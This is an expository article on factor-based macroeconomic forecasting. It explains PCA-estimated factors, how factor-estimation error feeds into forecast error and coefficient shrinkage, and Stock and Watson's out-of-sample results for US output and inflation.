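# Factor-based forecasting: how the accuracy of estimated latent factors affects out-of-sample predictions

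## Latent factors and the two-step forecast

Factor-based forecasting predicts one economic variable from many others. The forecaster condenses the others, often more than a hundred data series, into a handful of indexes, then uses those indexes as predictors in an ordinary regression. The indexes are estimates of latent factors, which are unobserved variables that move many observed series together. The usual example is the general state of the business cycle. Djogbenou (2026), in *Rolling Window Selection in FAR Models with Structural Instabilities*, traces the use of factor models in economics to work by Sargent and Sims and by Geweke in 1977, and their popularity in forecasting to James Stock and Mark Watson in 2002. Economists call the result a factor-augmented forecast or a diffusion index forecast. The second name comes from business-cycle research of the 1940s, in which Arthur Burns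 and Wesley Mitchell scored each series 100 if it rose, 50 if it was unchanged and 0 if it fell, and used the scores to summarise the direction of the group.

The standard US example is FRED-MD, a free database of monthly series on output, jobs, prices, housing, interest rates and more. It held 134 series when McCracken and Ng (2015) introduced it in *FRED-MD*. Many of these rise and fall together. In a recession, factories cut production, employers cut hours and jobs, and dozens of series turn down within a few months of each other. McCracken and Ng found that a single factor explains 75% of the variation in employment at goods-producing firms and 63% of the variation in industrial production. Consumer prices also move as a group, but mostly with a different factor. Eight factors together explain 48% of the variation in the panel, the full set of predictor series. The rest is specific to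 each series, and for 22 of them this specific part makes up about 90% of the variation.

The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis still publishes a new vintage of the database every month. A vintage is the figures as they stood on a given date, before later revisions. The set of series changes slightly over time. In 2016, the Institute for Supply Management had its survey series withdrawn, according to the bank's *Changes to FRED-MD*. By April 2026 the file had 126 series, according to macroforecast's software documentation page *FRED-MD* (2026).

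### The two equations

Write x_it for the value of series i in month t. There are N series and T months. The model of the panel is

x_it = λ_i'F_t + e_it

Here F_t is a list of r factors, with r much smaller than N. The list λ_i holds the loadings of series i, one per factor, and each loading measures how strongly the series responds to that factor. The expression λ_i'F_t is the sum of the factors, each multiplied by its loading. The remainder, e_it, is the idiosyncratic error, which reflects things such as a strike in one industry or a quirk of one survey.

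The variable to be forecast, the target, has its own equation:

y_(t+h) = α'F_t + β'W_t + ε_(t+h)

The horizon h is the number of months ahead, so y_(t+12) might be the growth of industrial production over the coming year. The vector α contains the coefficients on the factors. W_t contains observed predictors, usually a constant and the target's own recent values, and β contains their coefficients. The error ε_(t+h) is the part of the outcome that nobody could predict from F_t and W_t. If a forecaster knew the factors and the coefficients, the best available forecast at date T would be the conditional mean, α'F_T + β'W_T, and its error would be ε_(T+h).

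Regressing the target on all 134 series by least squares would fit a great deal of noise, with so many coefficients to estimate from only a few hundred months of data. With more series than months, the regression would have no unique solution. The factor model avoids these problems by assuming that a few common movements capture all the panel's information about the target. This assumption can fail, for example when one series carries useful information of its own.

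In *Forecasting Using Principal Components From a Large Number of Predictors*, Stock and Watson (2002) allow the idiosyncratic errors to persist over time and correlate weakly across series. Assuming uncorrelated errors would be unrealistic for economic data, since two measures of the money supply, for example, will share movements unrelated to the wider economy. The model does require every factor to matter for the panel as a whole, so that its share of the average series' variance does not shrink to zero as the panel grows.

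### From raw data to a forecast

Principal component analysis (PCA), the usual way of estimating the factors, needs series without trends. Most economic series have trends, so they must be transformed first, and FRED-MD provides a transformation code for each series. Industrial production becomes monthly growth (the change in its logarithm), the unemployment rate becomes its monthly change, and consumer prices become the change in the inflation rate. Interest-rate spreads stay as they are. McCracken and Ng (2020), in *FRED-QD*, the quarterly companion to the database, found that these choices of transformation can contribute substantially to forecast accuracy.

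Next the forecaster rescales every transformed series to have mean zero and variance one. PCA extracts the components that explain the most variance, so without this step the series with the largest swings would dominate the factors merely because of their units. In *Macroeconomic Forecasting Using Diffusion Indexes* (2002), Stock and Watson handle outliers by treating any value more than ten interquartile ranges from the median as missing. To fill gaps, they guess the missing values, estimate the factors, replace each guess with the value that the factors imply, and repeat.

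Now come the factors. PCA chooses factors and loadings together so as to make the panel's unexplained part as small as possible, which means minimising

(1/NT) Σ_i Σ_t (x_it − λ_i'F_t)²

The problem has an exact solution. Put the data in a matrix X with T rows and N columns, and compute the eigenvectors of X'X that belong to its r largest eigenvalues. Scaled so that the squared loadings on each factor average one, these eigenvectors are the estimated loadings λ̂_i. The estimated factors follow as

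F̂_t = (1/N) Σ_i λ̂_i x_it

An estimated factor is therefore a weighted average of that month's data, with the largest weights, positive or negative, on the series that respond most to the factor. Because idiosyncratic movements go in different directions, averaging largely cancels them and leaves the common movements. *Robust Tests for Factor-Augmented Regressions* (2025) uses plain averages of blocks of series instead of PCA, though it too describes PCA as the dominant method.

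The forecaster must also choose r, the number of factors. Under common criteria, the forecaster adds factors until the improvement in fit no longer justifies the penalty for each extra one. McCracken and Ng used one such criterion to arrive at the eight factors mentioned above. A forecasting regression need not use all the selected factors.

The remaining step is the regression, and here the dates need care. Suppose it is January 1970 and the target is industrial production growth over the next twelve months. Stock and Watson estimate the factors from data for January 1959 to January 1970. They then regress twelve-month growth on the factors at its starting date, but only for starting dates up to January 1969, because growth from any later month is not yet complete. This gives α̂ and β̂. Finally they insert the factor values for January 1970, which played no part in the regression, and obtain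 a forecast for January 1971:

ŷ_(T+h) = α̂'F̂_T + β̂'W_T

### Why rotation does no harm

The factors are not unique. If there are two, F_1 and F_2, we can replace them with their sum, G_1 = F_1 + F_2, and their difference, G_2 = F_1 − F_2. With suitably adjusted loadings, the new pair fits every series in the panel exactly as well as the old pair, so we cannot tell the pairs apart however much data we have. Economists call such a replacement a rotation. In general, replacing F_t with HF_t is a rotation for any invertible r × r matrix H.

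Because the factors can be rotated, it is hard to say what each one represents. Rotation doesn't change the forecast, though, since the coefficients adjust to offset it. Suppose α is (0.6, 0.2) and the current factors are F_1 = 2 and F_2 = 1. Their contribution to the forecast is 1.2 + 0.2 = 1.4. In the rotated version, G_1 = 3 and G_2 = 1, the coefficients become 0.4 and 0.2, and the contribution is still 1.2 + 0.2 = 1.4. Least squares makes this adjustment automatically if the regression includes all the factors in the set. Stock and Watson give this as a reason to focus on the forecasts rather than interpret the factors.

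In the simplest case, an estimated factor can change sign when one more month of data arrives. Its coefficient changes sign too, so the flip does not affect the forecast. The choice of rotation matters only when a researcher wants to interpret the estimated coefficients α̂ or attach confidence intervals to them. The researcher must then specify which rotation the coefficients refer to, as *Bootstrap inference in factor-augmented regressions with weak factors* (2025) points out.

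### Scoring a forecast out of sample

To test a forecasting method fairly, a researcher picks a past date, estimates the model using only data up to that date, makes a forecast and compares it with what happened, then moves forward one period and repeats the process. Rossi (2021), in *Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities*, calls this a pseudo out-of-sample exercise. The word "pseudo" fits because the researcher already knows what happened and often uses revised figures that weren't available at the time.

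Two common ways of choosing the estimation data as the forecast date moves forward are recursive and rolling windows. A recursive window uses everything from the start of the sample, so it grows by one observation each period. A rolling window uses only the most recent R observations. It has less data, but it discards old observations, which helps if the economy has changed. With either window, a proper out-of-sample exercise requires re-estimating everything inside the window, including the standardisation, the factors and the number of factors. The number of factors can change a lot. In McCracken and Ng's recursive estimates, it rises from two in early 1970 to seven or eight in the later years.

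The exercise produces a series of forecast errors. The mean squared error (MSE) is the average of their squares, so one large miss raises it more than several small ones. Some variables are much harder to forecast than others, which makes an MSE hard to interpret on its own, so researchers compare it with the MSE of a simple benchmark. For output or inflation, the benchmark is typically an autoregression, a regression of the target on its own past values. The relative MSE is the method's MSE divided by the benchmark's, and a value below 1 means the method did better.

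Studies of financial returns usually report the out-of-sample R² instead. In the form that Campbell and Thompson (2008), in *Predicting Excess Stock Returns Out of Sample*, use for stock returns, it is

R²_OS = 1 − Σ(y_t − ŷ_t)² / Σ(y_t − ȳ_t)²

where ŷ_t is the method's forecast and ȳ_t is the average of all the outcomes known before period t. Unlike the R² of an ordinary regression it can be negative, and it is whenever the historical average would have been the better forecast.

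In an invented example with four periods, the target grew by an average of 2% over the three periods before the first, so the historical average starts at 2%.

| Period | Actual growth (%) | Factor forecast | Autoregression | Historical average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | −2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Sum of squared errors | | 20 | 40 | 50 |

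The factor forecast's errors are 3, −3, −1 and 1, and their squares add up to 20. Its MSE is 20/4 = 5, against 40/4 = 10 for the autoregression, so its relative MSE is 0.5. Its out-of-sample R², which uses the historical average as the benchmark, is 1 − 20/50 = 0.6. Against that same benchmark, the relative MSE would be 20/50 = 0.4, which is one minus the R². Real gains are rarely so large. The positive R² values that Campbell and Thompson found for stock returns were small, though they argue that even these would have been useful to an investor.

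A good fit to past data does not guarantee good forecasts. Adding a predictor to a least-squares regression can never worsen the fit in the sample used to estimate it, even if the predictor is pure noise, but it can easily worsen the forecasts. When McCracken and Ng added a second factor to their model for forecasting industrial production twelve months ahead, the MSE for 1990–2003 rose from 9.22 to 11.20. Campbell and Thompson describe a starker case, in which a measure of consumption relative to wealth predicted monthly stock returns strikingly well in sample but failed to beat the historical average out of sample until they replaced every negative forecast with zero.

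Over-fitting of this kind is one danger. Another is that researchers who try many predictors and report the ones that worked will find flukes. A third is that a relationship that was real in the 1970s may no longer hold. Rossi thinks out-of-sample tests help with all three problems, but notes that researchers can also mine out-of-sample results by trying methods until one scores well. Francis Diebold has argued that these tests are not always the best way to check a specific feature of a model, because they may lose statistical power.

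### The cost of not seeing the factors

The two-step method produces the forecast α̂'F̂_T + β̂'W_T, while the ideal forecast is α'F_T + β'W_T. Djogbenou splits the total forecast error into three parts. The first is ε_(T+h), which no method can remove. The second comes from error in the coefficients, which affects any estimated regression. The third is specific to this method and is the factor error, the gap between F̂_T and the true factors after allowing for rotation.

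Stock and Watson proved that forecasts made with estimated factors converge to those made with the true factors as N and T both go to infinity, so in a large enough panel the error in the estimated factors would not matter. Actual panels have a hundred or so series, many of them noisy and some nearly duplicates. How much accuracy does a forecaster lose by using estimated factors, and how much of it could a better estimate recover?

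## How error in the estimated factors reaches the forecast

One line of algebra shows how the three parts of the forecast error combine. Take F_T and α to be already in the rotation that PCA delivers, so that the factor error is simply F̂_T − F_T. Subtracting the forecast, α̂'F̂_T + β̂'W_T, from the outcome, α'F_T + β'W_T + ε_(T+h), and adding and subtracting α'F̂_T along the way, gives

y_(T+h) − ŷ_(T+h) = ε_(T+h) − [(α̂ − α)'F̂_T + (β̂ − β)'W_T] − α'(F̂_T − F_T)

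The first term is the unpredictable noise. The bracket contains the errors in the coefficients, each multiplied by the current value of its predictor, so a badly estimated coefficient adds most to the forecast error in months when its predictor is unusually large in magnitude. The last term is the error in the estimated factors at the forecast date, multiplied by the true coefficients.

Suppose there is one factor and no other predictor. The true coefficient is 0.6 and the factor is now 2, so the conditional mean is 1.2. The forecaster estimates the coefficient as 0.5 and the factor as 2.3, so the forecast is 1.15. The coefficient error lowers the forecast by 0.1 × 2.3 = 0.23, and the factor error raises it by 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. The two errors nearly cancel here, but on another date they could both move the forecast in the same direction.

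Factor error also affects the bracketed term, because the regression that produced α̂ used noisy factor estimates from all the earlier months. The error therefore reaches the forecast directly through today's factor value and indirectly through the fitted coefficients.

### Bai and Ng's variance formula

Bai and Ng (2006), in *Confidence Intervals for Diffusion Index Forecasts and Inference for Factor-Augmented Regressions*, worked out how large these parts are in a large panel. Their variance for the forecast error is

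σ_ε² + (1/T) ẑ_T' Avar(δ̂) ẑ_T + (1/N) α̂' Avar(F̂_T) α̂

The vector ẑ_T stacks the current estimated factors and observed predictors, and δ̂ stacks their estimated coefficients. "Avar" means asymptotic variance. Avar(δ̂) is the variance of δ̂ multiplied by T, which approaches a constant as the sample grows. Avar(F̂_T) is the variance of the factor error multiplied by N.

σ_ε² is the variance of the unpredictable noise. The second term is the usual penalty for estimating a regression. With a constant, one factor of mean zero and variance one, and noise of constant variance, it equals σ_ε²(1 + F̂_T²)/T. For σ_ε² = 1 and 200 months, that averages 0.01 and rises to 0.025 when the factor is two standard deviations from its mean. The third term is the direct effect of factor error. With one factor it is α²v, where v is the variance of the factor error.

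The formula adds the two variances without a covariance term because the coefficient errors and the factor error at date T are independent in large samples. The coefficient errors depend mainly on the target's noise in past months, and the factor error depends on the idiosyncratic errors of the N series in month T.

To turn the variance into a prediction interval for the outcome, Bai and Ng assume that ε is normally distributed. Gonçalves, Perron and Djogbenou (2017) drop that assumption in *Bootstrap Prediction Intervals for Factor Models*. They use bootstrapping, simulating many artificial samples from the fitted model and forecasting in each.

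### How large is the factor error?

If the loadings were known, PCA's estimate of the factor would be a least-squares regression of that month's N data points on the N loadings. Barigozzi, Fresoli and Ruiz (2026), in *Mean Square Errors of factors extracted using principal components, linear projections*, use this simplification to obtain exact formulas for panels of any size. With one factor, the error is

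F̂_t − F_t = Σ_i λ_i e_it / Σ_i λ_i²

If the idiosyncratic errors are uncorrelated with common variance σ_e², and the squared loadings average one, then v = σ_e²/N, so doubling the number of equally good series halves v. In general, the mean squared error matrix of the factors is (Λ'Λ)⁻¹ Λ'Σ_eΛ (Λ'Λ)⁻¹, where Λ holds all the loadings and Σ_e is the covariance matrix of the idiosyncratic errors. This matrix still shrinks in proportion to 1/N if the correlations between idiosyncratic errors are weak. But positive correlation between the errors of similar series makes it larger, because errors that move together do not cancel in an average. This is one reason why adding data can reduce accuracy.

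McCracken and Ng's numbers give a rough estimate of v for FRED-MD. Eight factors explain 48% of the variation in 134 series, or 6% each on average, and leave 52% unexplained. For a factor of average strength, scaled to have variance one, v is roughly 0.52/(134 × 0.06), or 0.065. The first factor is stronger than average, so its v is smaller, and the later ones have a larger v. Correlated errors could easily double or triple these figures.

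A forecaster can also reduce v without new data by weighting the series better. PCA does not account for some series being noisier than others. If 100 series all have a loading of one, and half have noise variance 1 and half have noise variance 9, a plain average gives v = 0.05. The best weights, which are inversely proportional to the noise variance, give v = 0.018. The usual standardisation already achieves most of that gain because it shrinks the noisy series, and PCA on the standardised series gives v = 0.019.

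When N is small or moderate, Barigozzi and colleagues recommend a Kalman filter that allows for unequal noise. The filter also uses earlier months' data to estimate this month's factor. They find that these earlier data matter mainly when the factors are highly persistent, as they often are in economic data.

### More predictors, less error

In an ordinary regression with k predictors and T observations, error in the estimated coefficients adds about σ_ε²k/T to the variance of the forecast error. With 1,000 months of data, going from 10 predictors to 100 raises this amount from 0.01σ_ε² to 0.1σ_ε².

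A factor regression has only r factor coefficients, whether the panel holds 50 series or 500. An extra informative series makes the average that estimates the factor more accurate, so the third term in the variance formula falls while the second hardly changes. Bai and Ng also point out that the factor error disappears only if N grows. With a small, fixed set of series, the error remains however long the sample is, because each month has a new factor value that must be estimated from those few series.

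### Noisy factors shrink the coefficient

The indirect route is an instance of an old problem in statistics, the regression on a badly measured variable. Suppose the true factor F_t has variance one and the forecaster sees F̂_t = F_t + u_t, where the factor error u_t has variance v and is unrelated to both the factor and the target's noise. In a long sample, the least-squares coefficient tends to the covariance of F̂_t with the target divided by the variance of F̂_t:

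α̂ → α / (1 + v)

The numerator is α because u_t is uncorrelated with the target. The denominator is larger than one because u_t makes F̂_t more variable than F_t. The fitted coefficient is therefore too small in magnitude. Adding months of data does not reduce this bias, since each month's factor estimate has its own error, but adding series to the panel does.

*Bootstrapping factor-augmented regression models* (Gonçalves and Perron, 2011) covers the general case in which √T/N tends to a constant c instead of zero. The estimated coefficients then have a bias proportional to c, the factor-error variance and the true factor coefficients. If a factor does not help predict the target, its true coefficient is zero, so noise cannot shrink it.

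They also show that the coefficients on the observed predictors, β̂, are biased when those predictors are correlated with the factors. If the target's recent values move with the business cycle, the regression shifts some weight from the noisy factor to those values. This makes up for part of the lost information, so a forecaster who uses lags of the target may lose less accuracy from a noisy factor than the single-factor calculation implies.

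### An example with one factor

Suppose the factor and the target's noise each have variance 1, the coefficient is 1, and the sample is long enough that ordinary coefficient error is negligible. The target then has variance 2. A forecaster who knew the factor would have an MSE of 1 and an R² of 50%, the best possible values in this example.

With a noisy factor, the forecast is (F_T + u_T)/(1 + v). Its error is

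ε_(T+h) + F_T · v/(1 + v) − u_T/(1 + v)

The three pieces are unrelated, so their variances add:

MSE = 1 + v²/(1 + v)² + v/(1 + v)² = 1 + v/(1 + v)

R² = 1 − MSE/2 = 0.5/(1 + v)

| Factor-error variance v | Fitted coefficient | Extra MSE, v/(1+v) | First-order term, α²v | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0.5 | 33.3% |
| 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 40% |
| 0.025 | 0.976 | 0.024 | 0.025 | 48.8% |
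| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% |

Cutting v from 0.5 to 0.25 raises R² by nearly seven percentage points, while cutting it from 0.025 to zero would add just over one. For an average FRED-MD factor, v is roughly 0.065, which gives an R² of 46.9%. Tripling v lowers R² to 41.8%.

The first-order term α²v from the variance formula overstates the loss when v is large. It is the error a forecaster would make by applying the true coefficient to the noisy factor. Least squares does better because it estimates a smaller coefficient, which gives less weight to the unreliable predictor. The difference between the two columns is v²/(1 + v), which is negligible in the large panels the formula was designed for.

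The shrinkage is a bias if the aim is to estimate α, but it is the right response to a noisy factor if the aim is to forecast. At v = 0.5, correcting the coefficient back to one while keeping the noisy factor would raise the extra MSE from 0.333 to 0.5. The forecast is less accurate because the noisy factor has lost information.

For the same reason, some methods estimate the factors more accurately without improving the forecast. Barigozzi and colleagues show that a linear projection, which treats the factors as random and pulls their estimates towards zero, has a smaller mean squared error than the least-squares estimate. With one factor, the error falls from v to v/(1 + v). But the projection only multiplies the least-squares estimate by a constant, or rotates it if there are several factors, so the forecast stays the same. To improve the forecast, a method has to use information that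 the least-squares estimate lacks, for instance by weighting the series differently or by using earlier months.

The size of the bias depends on how the "true" coefficient is defined. Jiang, Uematsu and Yamagata (2025), in *Bias Correction in Factor-Augmented Regression Models with Weak Factors*, compare three rotations, which define slightly different true coefficients for α̂ to estimate but leave the forecast unchanged. In the one-factor example, with the estimated factor scaled to variance one, α̂ falls short of the true coefficient by a fraction of about 2v under the rotation that Bai and Ng use, about v/2 under a rotation built only from the true factors and loadings, and zero under a third, which uses the estimated factor to define the true coefficient.

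For researchers who want the coefficient itself, Jiang and colleagues propose a correction that uses the 1/N rate. They split the series in the panel into two halves, estimate the factors and the regression in each, and average the two sets of coefficients. Because each half has half as many series, the factor-error variance is about twice as large, and so is the bias. Subtracting this average from twice the full-panel estimate cancels the bias when all the factors are strong, but only reduces it when some are weak.

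### The conditions on N and T

Bai and Ng leave the shrinkage out of their formula by assuming √T/N → 0, which requires the number of series to grow faster than the square root of the number of months. Sampling error in a coefficient is of order 1/√T, while the bias from noisy factors is of order 1/N, or 1/T if that is larger. Divided by the sampling error, the bias is of order √T/N, so it becomes negligible under this condition. Fosten (2017) notes in *Confidence Intervals in Regressions with Estimated Factors and Idiosyncratic Components* that the researcher can then treat the estimated factors as if they were the true ones.

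That result is more favourable than the one for an older type of estimated predictor, which Adrian Pagan analysed in 1984. That predictor is a fitted value from a first regression, such as a measure of expected inflation. The same errors in the first regression's coefficients affect every fitted value, so they do not average out over the months, and their effect remains as large as ordinary sampling error. Factor errors, by contrast, come from a new set of N idiosyncratic errors each month, and averaging across the series removes most of them.

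The other condition, √N/T → 0, ensures that error in the loadings adds little to the factor error at any one date. PCA estimates the loadings from T months of data, but the simple formulas for v treat them as known.

With 134 series and 40 years of monthly data, √T/N is 0.16 and √N/T is 0.02. The conditions on these ratios describe what happens in the limit, so they give no threshold for how small the ratios must be in a finite sample. They also leave out the constants. In the one-factor example with v = 0.065, the coefficient falls short by about 0.06. This bias is larger than the coefficient's standard error with 480 months, which is about 0.05, even though √T/N is only 0.16.

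Neither condition makes the direct effect of factor error negligible. In the variance formula, the coefficient term shrinks like 1/T and the factor term like 1/N, so the factor term is negligible by comparison only if T/N goes to zero, which requires far more series than months. Monthly US panels have three or four months for every series, so the factor term may well be the larger of the two.

Fosten found that estimation error can matter even when √T/N → 0 if the forecaster adds the estimated idiosyncratic component of one series, x_1t − λ̂_1'F̂_t, to the regression. A forecaster might do this when that series carries useful information of its own. The error in the estimated loading, λ̂_1, depends on the number of months, so adding more series does not remove it. This error makes the coefficient on the factor less certain. In simulations with 200 series, 400 months and a factor that was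 weak relative to the noise, nominal 95% intervals for that coefficient contained the true value only 80% of the time. Fosten's adjustment raised this to 94%.

### Why outcomes hide factor error

Bai and Ng tested their formula on simulated data, where the true factors are known. They generated two persistent factors and gave each series loadings drawn at random between zero and one. The target, four periods ahead, was 1 + F_1t + F_2t plus noise. In their hardest data generating process, DGP 4, the idiosyncratic errors had unequal variances and were correlated across series. The correlation was 0.5 between neighbours, halved with each further place, and was zero beyond ten places.

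For each sample, they computed a 95% interval for the conditional mean and another for the outcome, and counted how often each contained the true value. Method A estimates the factor-error variance as if the idiosyncratic errors were uncorrelated and had equal variances. Method C allows for correlation and estimates it from only a small subset of the series. The last column gives the results when the factors are known.

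| N | T | Outcome, method A | Conditional mean, method A | Conditional mean, method C | Conditional mean, factors known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 94% | 82% | 85% | 91% |
| 50 | 100 | 95% | 83% | 90% | 93% |
| 50 | 200 | 94% | 65% | 69% | 95% |
| 100 | 200 | 95% | 83% | 90% | 94% |
| 200 | 200 | 95% | 85% | 93% | 94% |
| 100 | 400 | 95% | 80% | 93% | 94% |

With 50 series and 200 periods, method A's intervals contained the conditional mean only 65% of the time but the outcome 94% of the time. With the same numbers of series and periods but uncorrelated errors of equal variance, they contained the conditional mean 94% of the time and the outcome 96% of the time.

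A rough calculation explains most of the contrast. If the loadings are known and the target's noise has a variance of one, factor error adds about 0.07 to the forecast variance when the idiosyncratic errors are uncorrelated, and about 0.19 with the correlations in this design. Coefficient error adds about 0.015 in either case. Method A therefore uses a variance of about 0.08 in its interval for the conditional mean, when the true figure is about 0.20. The interval is a third too short and should contain the conditional mean about 80% of the time. For the outcome, both variances include the noise, so method A uses 1.08 instead of 1.20. Its interval is then only 5% too short and should still contain the outcome 94% of the time.

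The simulated coverage of 65% is well below 80%, probably because PCA must also estimate the loadings, and with only 50 series the correlated errors make the weaker of the two factors hard to pick out. Method C helped little at that size because it had only seven series from which to estimate the correlations. Adding periods did not help either, because it reduces the coefficient error but not the factor error at the forecast date. The part of the variance that method A gets wrong therefore becomes a larger share of the total.

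In practice, forecasters never observe the conditional mean, so they can only compare forecasts with outcomes, which contain all the noise. In the rough calculation, reducing the factor error from 0.19 to 0.07 removes more than half of the avoidable error but lowers the MSE by only 10%, from 1.20 to 1.08. The proportional gain is smaller for targets that are harder to predict. If the noise variance were 9 instead of 1, as for a target with an R² of around 10–20%, the MSE would fall by little more than 1%. A real improvement in the factors can easily go unnoticed in a few decades of data.

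### Does the loss vanish in large panels?

Stock and Watson proved that the loss from estimating the factors disappears as N and T both go to infinity, whichever grows faster. If the loadings were known, a large N would be enough, because the factor error would be an average of weakly related idiosyncratic errors. When the loadings are unknown, T has to grow as well. Most of the proof shows that, in the limit, PCA on the noisy panel picks out the same components as PCA on its common part.

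The theorem concerns a limit and gives no rate. Bai and Ng later showed that the error in the conditional mean shrinks like one over the square root of N or T, whichever is smaller. In a panel of about a hundred series, the remaining error can be appreciable. A forecaster also cannot let N go to infinity in practice, because after the main series on output, jobs, prices and interest rates, the next hundred are likely to be finer breakdowns of the same things.

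Stock and Watson examined finite panels themselves, by simulation. They measured how close the forecast with estimated factors came to the forecast with known factors, on a scale where 1 means identical. Both forecasts used estimated coefficients. Some of the results, for the case where the forecaster knows how many factors there are, were:

| Periods T | Series N | Factors | Closeness to the known-factor forecast |
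|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 50 | 2 | 0.90 |
| 25 | 50 | 5 | 0.65 |
| 50 | 50 | 5 | 0.82 |
| 100 | 100 | 5 | 0.93 |
| 100 | 250 | 5 | 0.96 |
| 100 | 500 | 5 | 0.98 |
| 100 | 100 | 10 | 0.83 |

In the one-factor example this measure equals 1/(1 + v), the share of the attainable R² that the forecast achieves. A closeness of 0.82 would reduce an attainable R² of 50% to 41%, and 0.98 would reduce it to 49%. With a panel of 100 series, estimating ten factors loses more than twice as much of the attainable R² as estimating five.

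In these designs, the idiosyncratic errors are uncorrelated across series and over time. Stock and Watson also ran a design with 100 periods, 250 series and every complication at once: persistent factors that affect the series with a lag, correlated errors, drifting loadings, and a quarter of the series unrelated to the factors. The closeness fell to 0.57. They concluded that the theory is a useful guide for panels of the usual macroeconomic size, and most of their results for such panels support this, with values above 0.9. But the loss is large in the last design, which has several features of real data.

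### When a better factor pays

In the one-factor case, the extra MSE from factor error is α²v/(1 + v), so a better estimate of the factor helps appreciably only if neither v nor α is close to zero. If v is already 0.02, a perfect estimate would recover only 2% of the attainable R². If a factor does not predict the target, estimating it much more accurately does not improve the forecast, even if the factor explains much of the panel. PCA ranks factors by how much of the panel they explain, without regard to the target, so the factors it estimates most accurately may not be the ones that predict the target.

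The calculation also assumes that the coefficient stays the same after the estimation sample ends. Suppose that it was one throughout the sample and changes to a just before the forecast. The forecaster still uses 1/(1 + v), and the MSE becomes

1 + a² + (1 − 2a)/(1 + v)

At a = 1, this expression reduces to the earlier result. At a = 0.5, the last term disappears and the MSE is 1.25 whatever the value of v, so a more accurate factor brings no gain. Below 0.5, a more accurate factor raises the MSE, because its coefficient estimated from the old data is larger and the forecaster still uses it. If the relationship breaks down and a = 0, the MSE is 1.67 with v = 0.5 and 1.98 with v = 0.025.

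## Stock and Watson's forecasts from 215 US series, and the later record

With real data, the only way to check factor forecasts is to compare their errors with those of forecasts made without factors. Stock and Watson made that comparison in 2002 for eight monthly US variables. Four measure real activity: industrial production, personal income excluding government transfers, manufacturing and trade sales, and nonfarm employment. The other four are price indexes: consumer prices, consumer prices excluding food and energy, the consumer spending deflator, and producer prices for finished goods.

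Stock and Watson picked 215 monthly series by judgement to cover 14 areas of the economy, with a sample period from January 1959 to December 1998. Only 149 were available for the whole period. The rest started late, ended early or had gaps, so estimating factors from the full panel required the iterative procedure for missing values.

Stock and Watson forecast growth in the real variables over the next 6, 12 or 24 months. For prices, they forecast the change in inflation, meaning average inflation over those months minus inflation in the latest month. Each month from January 1970, they repeated the procedure on the data up to that month, from screening for outliers to choosing the number of factors and lags. At the 12-month horizon this produced 336 forecasts, the last made in December 1997.

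Stock and Watson tried three versions of the factor forecast: the current factors alone, the current factors with lags of the target, and the current factors with lags of both the target and the factors. They used an information criterion to choose the number of factors and lags.

The rivals were of four kinds:

- an autoregression with up to six lags, which is the benchmark for every relative MSE below
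- a vector autoregression (VAR), in which each of three variables depends on past values of all three: real activity, inflation and the three-month Treasury bill rate
- a regression on leading indicators, eleven for real activity and eight for inflation
- for inflation only, a Phillips curve, which predicts inflation from unemployment, with adjustments for food and energy prices and for the Nixon administration's wage and price controls

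The leading indicators were a hard benchmark to beat because Stock and Watson had chosen them partly for how well they forecast over the previous two decades. This method therefore had some benefit of hindsight.

### Real activity

These are the relative MSEs at 12 months, with standard errors in parentheses:

| Method | Industrial production | Personal income | Sales | Employment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
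| Leading indicators | 0.86 (0.27) | 0.97 (0.21) | 0.82 (0.25) | 0.89 (0.23) |
| VAR | 0.97 (0.07) | 0.98 (0.05) | 0.98 (0.04) | 1.05 (0.09) |
| Factors, with lags of factors and target | 0.57 (0.27) | 0.77 (0.14) | 0.48 (0.25) | 0.91 (0.13) |
| Factors, with lags of target | 0.63 (0.25) | 0.86 (0.16) | 0.57 (0.24) | 0.99 (0.31) |
| Factors alone | 0.52 (0.26) | 0.86 (0.16) | 0.56 (0.23) | 0.92 (0.26) |

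The autoregression's root mean squared error for industrial production was 4.9 percentage points of growth over the year. A relative MSE of 0.57 corresponds to an error of 3.7 points. The version with all the lags beat every rival in 10 of the 12 combinations of variable and horizon, all except employment at 6 and 12 months. Its lead over the leading indicators was widest at the longest horizon. For industrial production, the two methods had nearly equal relative MSEs at 6 months, 0.69 and 0.70, but at 24 months the factor forecast's was still 0.57 while the leading indicators' had risen to 1.09, worse than the autoregression.

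Stock and Watson were surprised that the factors did about as well without lags of the target. The factors apparently already contained nearly all the information in past industrial production that helped predict its future.

The standard errors are large. The figure of 0.57 for industrial production has a standard error of 0.27, so it is only 1.6 standard errors below 1, and on this measure alone the gain could be luck. The 336 forecasts overlap heavily because those made one month apart share eleven of their twelve months. They cover only 28 separate years, so a few recessions can determine the result.

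A second measure gives firmer results. Stock and Watson estimated the weight w in

outcome = w × (factor forecast) + (1 − w) × (autoregressive forecast) + error

If the factor forecast held no information that the autoregression lacked, w would be zero. For industrial production at 12 months it was 0.76, with a standard error of 0.13. A forecast can get a positive weight without having the lower MSE, so this test is easier to pass than a comparison of MSEs. But an estimate this far from zero is strong evidence that the factors contributed something.

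### Inflation

| Method, 12 months ahead | Consumer prices | Consumer spending deflator | Without food and energy | Producer prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading indicators | 0.79 (0.15) | 0.95 (0.12) | 1.00 (0.16) | 0.82 (0.15) |
| Phillips curve | 0.82 (0.13) | 0.92 (0.10) | 0.79 (0.18) | 0.87 (0.14) |
| VAR | 0.91 (0.09) | 1.02 (0.06) | 0.99 (0.05) | 1.29 (0.14) |
| Factors, with lags of factors and target | 0.72 (0.14) | 0.90 (0.09) | 0.84 (0.15) | 0.83 (0.13) |
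| Factors alone | 1.30 (0.16) | 1.40 (0.16) | 1.55 (0.31) | 2.40 (0.88) |
| One factor, with lags of target | 0.64 (0.15) | 0.77 (0.12) | 0.71 (0.17) | 0.76 (0.16) |

Without lagged inflation, the factor forecasts were worse than the autoregression for all four indexes. The definition of the target may explain this. Suppose inflation jumps from 3% to 8% in one month because of a spike in petrol prices, then returns to 3% for the following year. The target is then 3 − 8 = −5. An autoregression estimated on past data can capture the tendency of such jumps to reverse. The factors are averages over many series, so a jump specific to one price index has little effect on them. Even perfectly estimated factors would therefore lack some of the information in the target's own history.

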